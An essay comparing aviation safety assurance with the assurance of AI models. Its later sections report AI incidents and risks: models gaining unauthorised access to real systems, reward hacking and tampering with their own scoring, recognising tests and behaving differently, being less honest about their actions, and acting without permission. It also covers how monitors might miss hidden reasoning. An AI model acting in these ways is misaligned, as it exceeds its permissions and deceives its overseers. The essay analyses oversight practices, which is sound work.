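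The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors, missed the main dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The people who produced it widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work then became a paperwork exercise, much as surgical checklists can become box-ticking.

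In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave wrote that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority (2014).

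### Confirmation bias and the defenders' reply

Nancy Leveson, who also worked on the satellite study of MC/DC, thinks the problem goes beyond careless work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias among the faults she identifies. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A regulator who reads a well-organised argument may follow its reasoning instead of asking what it leaves out. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

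Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, consider confirmation bias a credible concern. They say other objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, and that people could question any safety activity in the same way. In *NYTimes* (2014), a post to a system safety mailing list, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why the designees who review aircraft software for the FAA would not suffer from the same bias. Another post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. Its author saw no systematic bias, though this is one person's experience.

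The 737 MAX supports their reply. Boeing was not writing a safety case of this kind, yet it tested its assumption about pilots in an unrealistically simple simulation, so people can favour a convenient conclusion under either system.

However, a list protects against omissions because it includes checks that the developer might not have chosen. MC/DC, for example, found errors in the satellite software that its own testers had missed. A developer who writes a free-form argument can leave out an awkward subject without breaking any rule.

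UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, combines the two methods by requiring a safety case and supplying long lists of hazards, conditions and common mistakes for the developer to consider. If an entry doesn't apply, the developer generally has to explain why. A list that mentioned wheelchair users would prompt the pedestrian detector's developers to test for them even if nobody on the team had thought of it. Another remedy is Assurance 2.0, which Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield. It makes defeaters part of the safety case, so reviewers can see which doubts the developers considered.

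Neither method specifies when the argument is strong enough. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety. Some researchers have tried to quantify how much confidence an argument deserves, but Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that practitioners could trust the results (*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). Proponents usually offered an example that gave a plausible answer instead of testing their technique in an experiment or against past cases. An assessor of the pedestrian detector would still have to judge whether 93% accuracy is enough, and whether the developers have looked hard enough for the people it misses.

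## Could the same discipline be applied to large language models and their developers?

The developers and assessors of a pedestrian detector can at least argue about how well it does its one job, but a large language model has no single job to assess. It is a network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions. Companies also use these models as agents, which can run programs, use websites and change files. Machine-learning researchers already have checklists, but they wrote them for research papers and commercial software, which nobody has to certify.

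### Checklists in machine learning

In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, started a reproducibility programme because researchers often couldn't repeat each other's results. The organisers asked authors to release their code and answer a checklist about their data and experiments, and invited volunteers to try to reproduce the papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half the year before to about three-quarters. The organisers introduced several measures together, so nobody can tell how much the checklist contributed. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

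NeurIPS still requires a checklist, but an author can answer "no" to an item without automatic rejection, so it is closer to a disclosure form than to a list of objectives. For the 2024 conference, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors a language model that checked their answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reports that over 70% of the authors who responded found the model useful, but that authors could raise the scores it gave them by inventing justifications.

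*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), written at Google, sets out 28 tests for teams that run models in live products, with seven each on data, the model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so excellent data checks can't make up for poor monitoring. One test compares the inputs a model receives in service with its training data, which would catch the scaling fault in the runway sign example. Unlike an aviation level, the score doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

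Model cards are short documents that state what a model is for, where people shouldn't use it and how well it performs for different groups. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out limitations and evaluation. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 models, downloads tended to rise. Downloads measure popularity, though, and nobody seems to have shown that cards reduce harm.

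### What aviation assumes about a product

Aviation engineers need to know what a product does, where it will work and what could go wrong before they can choose an assurance level. They also assume that the version in service is the approved one, and that it will behave as it did in tests. Collins's altitude adviser fits these assumptions well, while a general-purpose language model fits them badly:

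| Assumption | Altitude adviser | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Defined function | Suggest the best cruising altitude | Respond to almost any request |
| Bounded operating conditions | Ranges of weight, wind and temperature | Any text, and often any file or website |
| List of hazards | A suggestion that is too high or too low | Depends on the user's purpose and the model's tools |
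| Stable version | Each new model needs approval | Developers replace models often, and customers change the instructions and tools |
| Tests that predict service | The same inputs give the same suggestion | The model may recognise a test |

The first step, grading the software to decide how strict its objectives should be, is difficult because a language model has no single defined function. One user may ask it for a birthday poem, and another may have it change the settings of a hospital's computers. If engineers grade the model by its most dangerous use, the strictest objectives apply to the poem too. If they grade each use separately, the developer can't do the work alone, because it doesn't know what its customers will build.

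Nobody can list the hazards by going through an agent's possible actions, either. An agent that chooses one of 20 tools at each of ten steps can follow about 10 trillion different sequences, not counting the inputs it could give each tool.

A customer can restore several of the assumptions behind aerospace assurance by narrowing the task. Suppose an airline uses a language model only to sort mechanics' reports into 12 categories, and ordinary code rejects any other output. The airline then has a defined function and a short list of possible errors. It can test the model on real reports and repeat the tests before accepting a new version. This is a good way to use a language model where mistakes matter, but it gives up most of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model attractive.

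The pace of development is another obstacle. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, the top model on its capabilities index changed about every seven weeks. Four years have passed since Avidyne first expected PilotEye to be approved within a year, and at that rate the top model would change about 30 times over the same period. The FAA's 2003 order gave a review leader six weeks to write up one audit, which is most of the time a model would spend at the top.

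Test results are also weaker evidence about a language model than about a sign detector. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that language models can often recognise a test, and that some behave differently when they do. Tests can have ordinary gaps too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks. The staff saw failures that the pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access while it wrote new evaluations.

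Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a similar experience after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026. It wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of behaviour so far from what the developers intended. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. These may catch the same problem next time, but the company still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

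### Controls on a laboratory's own work

A laboratory's operations are much easier to specify than its models. An engineer can check whether a test computer can reach the internet before the test begins. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces them to a misconfigured evaluation environment at an outside partner, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities.

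Checking that connection is much like the elevator-lock check on a pilot's checklist. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests them with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

The table below combines Anthropic's measures with a release gate from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The last column suggests what an auditor might ask to see:

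| Operation | Control | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set-up | Confirm that the task has a solution | A worked solution dated before the first run |
| Network isolation | Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation | The configuration and the result of a connection test |
| Instructions to the model | State the targets, permitted actions and network limits | The exact prompt for each run |
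| Access rights | Reduce the number of accounts with standing access to model parameters | Lists of accounts before and after |
| Training tasks | Certify each corrected task again before using it | A signed review of a numbered version |
| Monitoring | End any run that goes outside its limits, and alert a person | A log of alerts and responses |
| Release | Require a safety review before internal use and another before release | The evidence, the decision and any dissent |

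Anthropic asks testers to confirm that a task has a solution because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. It also wants network limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the computer and gives the model access. In the July incidents, the models had been told they had no access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to treat real systems as simulated.

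Training needs similar controls. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a task has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, wrote a common specification, rebuilt its review process and flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults. It allowed flagged tasks back only after somebody had corrected them.

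An aviation engineer would recognise this as configuration management and change control. It also has a familiar weakness. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training for longer.

For this control, Anthropic has evidence connecting a fault in the process to dangerous behaviour in the product, a connection nobody has been able to make between MC/DC and aircraft accidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating, then put it through simulated versions of several 2026 incidents. The model attacked simulated computer systems and tampered with its own scoring. It misbehaved more than the same model did before that training, and more than several public Claude models did.

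The experiment doesn't show how much harm an ordinary lapse does, because a model trained on 80 flawed tasks sees a much higher concentration of them than one trained on a mixture in which about a tenth are faulty. Anthropic also says that flawed tasks are not the only cause of misalignment, so removing them all would still leave an unknown amount of risk.

A list of controls also protects only the operations someone has put on it. That spring, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual job. Most teams had met them by early summer, but the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar noted that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months.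 Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a separate lapse, in which Anthropic's existing filters to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Inspectors who compare an aircraft's software with its records look for this kind of mismatch. A laboratory could check for it by sending a harmless test request through every channel each day and confirming that the filter responds.

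Controls during a run also have to work quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security limits, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Up to an hour could therefore pass before a pause, a long time for an agent that can act every few seconds. Anthropic's classifier blocks suspicious actions before they run, but only if it recognises them.

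AI laboratories are also beginning to write something like problem reports. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a framework under which OpenAI's researchers report unexpected behaviour to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate. OpenAI published six cases alongside the framework in September 2026, the earliest from October 2025. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. Aviation developers must disclose their open problem reports. OpenAI notes that the AI industry has no common standard for what to disclose, so an outsider can't tell whether a company with few reports has few problems.

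### OpenAI's safety documents for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards. It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability can bring complex new behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main guidelines:

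- Use people and AI agents to find flaws in the training data, and penalise models that exploit their test environments.
- Track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- Keep automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before an answer.
- Have models from the training run attack the isolated environments, so that engineers can find and close gaps.
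- Store records of the agents' activity in a form that nobody can edit later.
- Monitor runs live, alert a person on call and pause a run automatically before it causes harm.

An auditor could check several of these without understanding the model, for example by trying to change a stored record. The rule about graders matters because if a grader lowers the score whenever a model writes that it plans to cheat, training may teach the model to leave out the plan and cheat anyway, which would give monitors less evidence. Anthropic found that it had broken this rule in a fraction of its runs because of misconfigurations, so a written policy isn't enough. An auditor would need to see each run's settings.

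The threshold for recognising tests is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer blocks any model that mentions being in a test in more than 5% of its transcripts. A model that recognises 30% of tests but mentions it only one time in ten would score 3% and pass. A fall in the score between versions could mean that the tests have become more realistic or that the model is less likely to mention a test when it recognises one.

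The timing of the reviews is a strength because, like the FAA's midpoint audits, they take place while the developer can still change the work. According to OpenAI's November account, the reviews also extend beyond training, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI had already applied a similar gate in August, when it kept many cyber-related workloads paused until their computing environments met a new security standard.

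These gates can stop a product. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, less than a month after releasing the original. In an interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the new model was less honest with users about what it had done and more often went ahead without permission. The decision is useful evidence because a gate that never rejects anything is hard to distinguish from a formality. Still, OpenAI itself chose the standard, ran the tests and made the decision.

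OpenAI's published guidelines also leave open how much evidence is enough. Assurance specialists have raised broader doubts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, finds significant limitations in how AI researchers have borrowed safety cases from other industries.

OpenAI's leaders later suggested a rough equivalent of assurance levels. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a poorer guide to harm than aviation's severity classes, because a model that predicts text very well can do little harm if it has no tools, while a weaker one may control something important. OpenAI's chief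 scientist acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore become subject to stricter rules too late.

### Outside auditors

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of AI developers, so outside review is no longer entirely voluntary. An audit's value depends on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the developer's own safety policy, a company that promises little can pass easily. In aviation's first audit, auditors guard against this by evaluating the plans themselves.

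Developers have some outside requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties its risk processes to California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act, and draws on standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. thezvi reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027. A body that the three largest laboratories control would need an outside check, like the FAA's and EASA's acceptance of DO-178C.

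Voluntary arrangements give some idea of what independent auditors could do. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

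- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim supports the two before it. If a model can subvert a safeguard without leaving visible reasoning, clean internal records are much weaker evidence. Spelling out the claims lets an auditor who rejects the last one see which other conclusions to doubt.

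Apollo will publish two reports that include questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This limits the use of interviews, which help FAA auditors catch box-ticking. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi argues that these terms fall short.

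At Epoch's rate, the top model would change twice during Apollo's four months. A conclusion about one model's behaviour may therefore be out of date by the time Apollo publishes it. Conclusions about how OpenAI vets training tasks or controls access will last longer, because the same staff and systems produce the next model. This is a good reason to audit the organisation even if the results reveal little about any particular model.

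Outsiders have already found problems that OpenAI missed. After a pause, the company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with extra safeguards and no internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks later the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's own teams had also been looking for such weaknesses, so the result supports the kind of independent checking that DO-178C requires at its higher levels.

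### Applying aviation's rules to written instructions

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that aviation's rules could apply to the documents that govern a model, even though nobody can trace the model's parameters to requirements. These documents include system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model. People can read them, and they change only when somebody edits them.

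The paper borrows three requirements from DO-178C and DO-330. A document should link each rule to a way of checking it, define what evidence would be enough, and state when the document itself stops being valid. The last requirement comes from tool qualification, where a developer who moves a qualified tool to a new computing environment has to show that the qualification still holds. Companies usually assume that a system prompt remains valid until something goes wrong.

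For an agent that handles refunds, the instruction "Approve reasonable refunds" would fail all three requirements. A better version might allow refunds of up to $50 on orders less than 30 days old, have a supervisor check 20 random decisions a week against that rule, and require a review whenever the company changes the model or the refund policy.

In the paper, five AI models scored 34 real documents on seven qualities, each worth one point. The average total was about 2.6, and 32 of the documents fell below the pass mark of 3.5. None of them stated when it would expire. The author acknowledges that the evidence is circular, since he designed the scoring. The models' agreement doesn't show that the seven qualities matter. Showing that they do would require data on whether agents with higher-scoring documents cause fewer problems, which the paper leaves for future work.

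The proposal is sensible and would take little effort, and an expiry rule would be particularly useful because models change so often. But the paper acknowledges that even a complete document can't force a model to obey it. The agent could read the improved instructions and still approve a $500 refund. The company would be better protected if ordinary code rejected any refund above $50, and it could then apply DO-178C's methods to that code.

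### Certifying a failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying a model's behaviour rather than its documentation. A regulator would publicly set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then sample the model's behaviour to show that its failure rate stays below that limit. They argue that an AI company's process records contain no claim that a later test could disprove, whereas anyone could repeat the sampling test. The test also needs no access to the model's parameters, and the developer could automate it for every new version.

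Their example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The method takes an image the network classifies correctly and makes many small random changes, such as glare or scratches on the lens. For each altered image, it records the highest score the network gives to a wrong answer. If those scores fit a normal distribution, the developer can use the curve to calculate the chance that a wrong answer will score above a set limit. The developer repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality.

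Levy and Perl set the acceptable failure rate at 10⁻⁹ per hour, borrowing aviation's figure for catastrophic failures. They say that the developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance but don't give it. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

images, even if the measured failure rate is zero. Processing a billion images per second would take about 73 years.

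The certificate would also omit some important failures, such as a pedestrian the network misses in the unaltered image, because the method starts from images the network gets right. The method measures failures per image, but the limit is per hour. At ten images a second, one failure in a billion images would be 36,000 times the hourly limit if every failure mattered. The calculation also depends on the extreme end of a fitted curve. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, while 1,000 samples usually reach only a little beyond three.

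Language models make the fitting harder. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true figures of 94.61% and 93.84%. That would be accurate enough to show that a model is right about 94% of the time, but not to show a failure rate of one in a billion, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times that rate.

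Levy and Perl present their scheme as following aviation's example, but aviation has never held software to a numerical target. Their case study is a proof of concept with no measured results, and they list certifying a deployed system as future work.

Their idea of a public limit could still work for a narrow task with a less demanding target. Suppose the airline that sorts mechanics' reports will accept one serious error in 1,000 reports. If the model makes no serious errors on 4,600 real reports chosen at random, the airline can be 99% confident of meeting the limit without assuming anything about the shape of a curve. An expert who needs two minutes per report would take about 153 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to check the answers. If the airline adopted a new model every seven weeks and used fresh reports each time, checking would take more than half of that expert's working hours.
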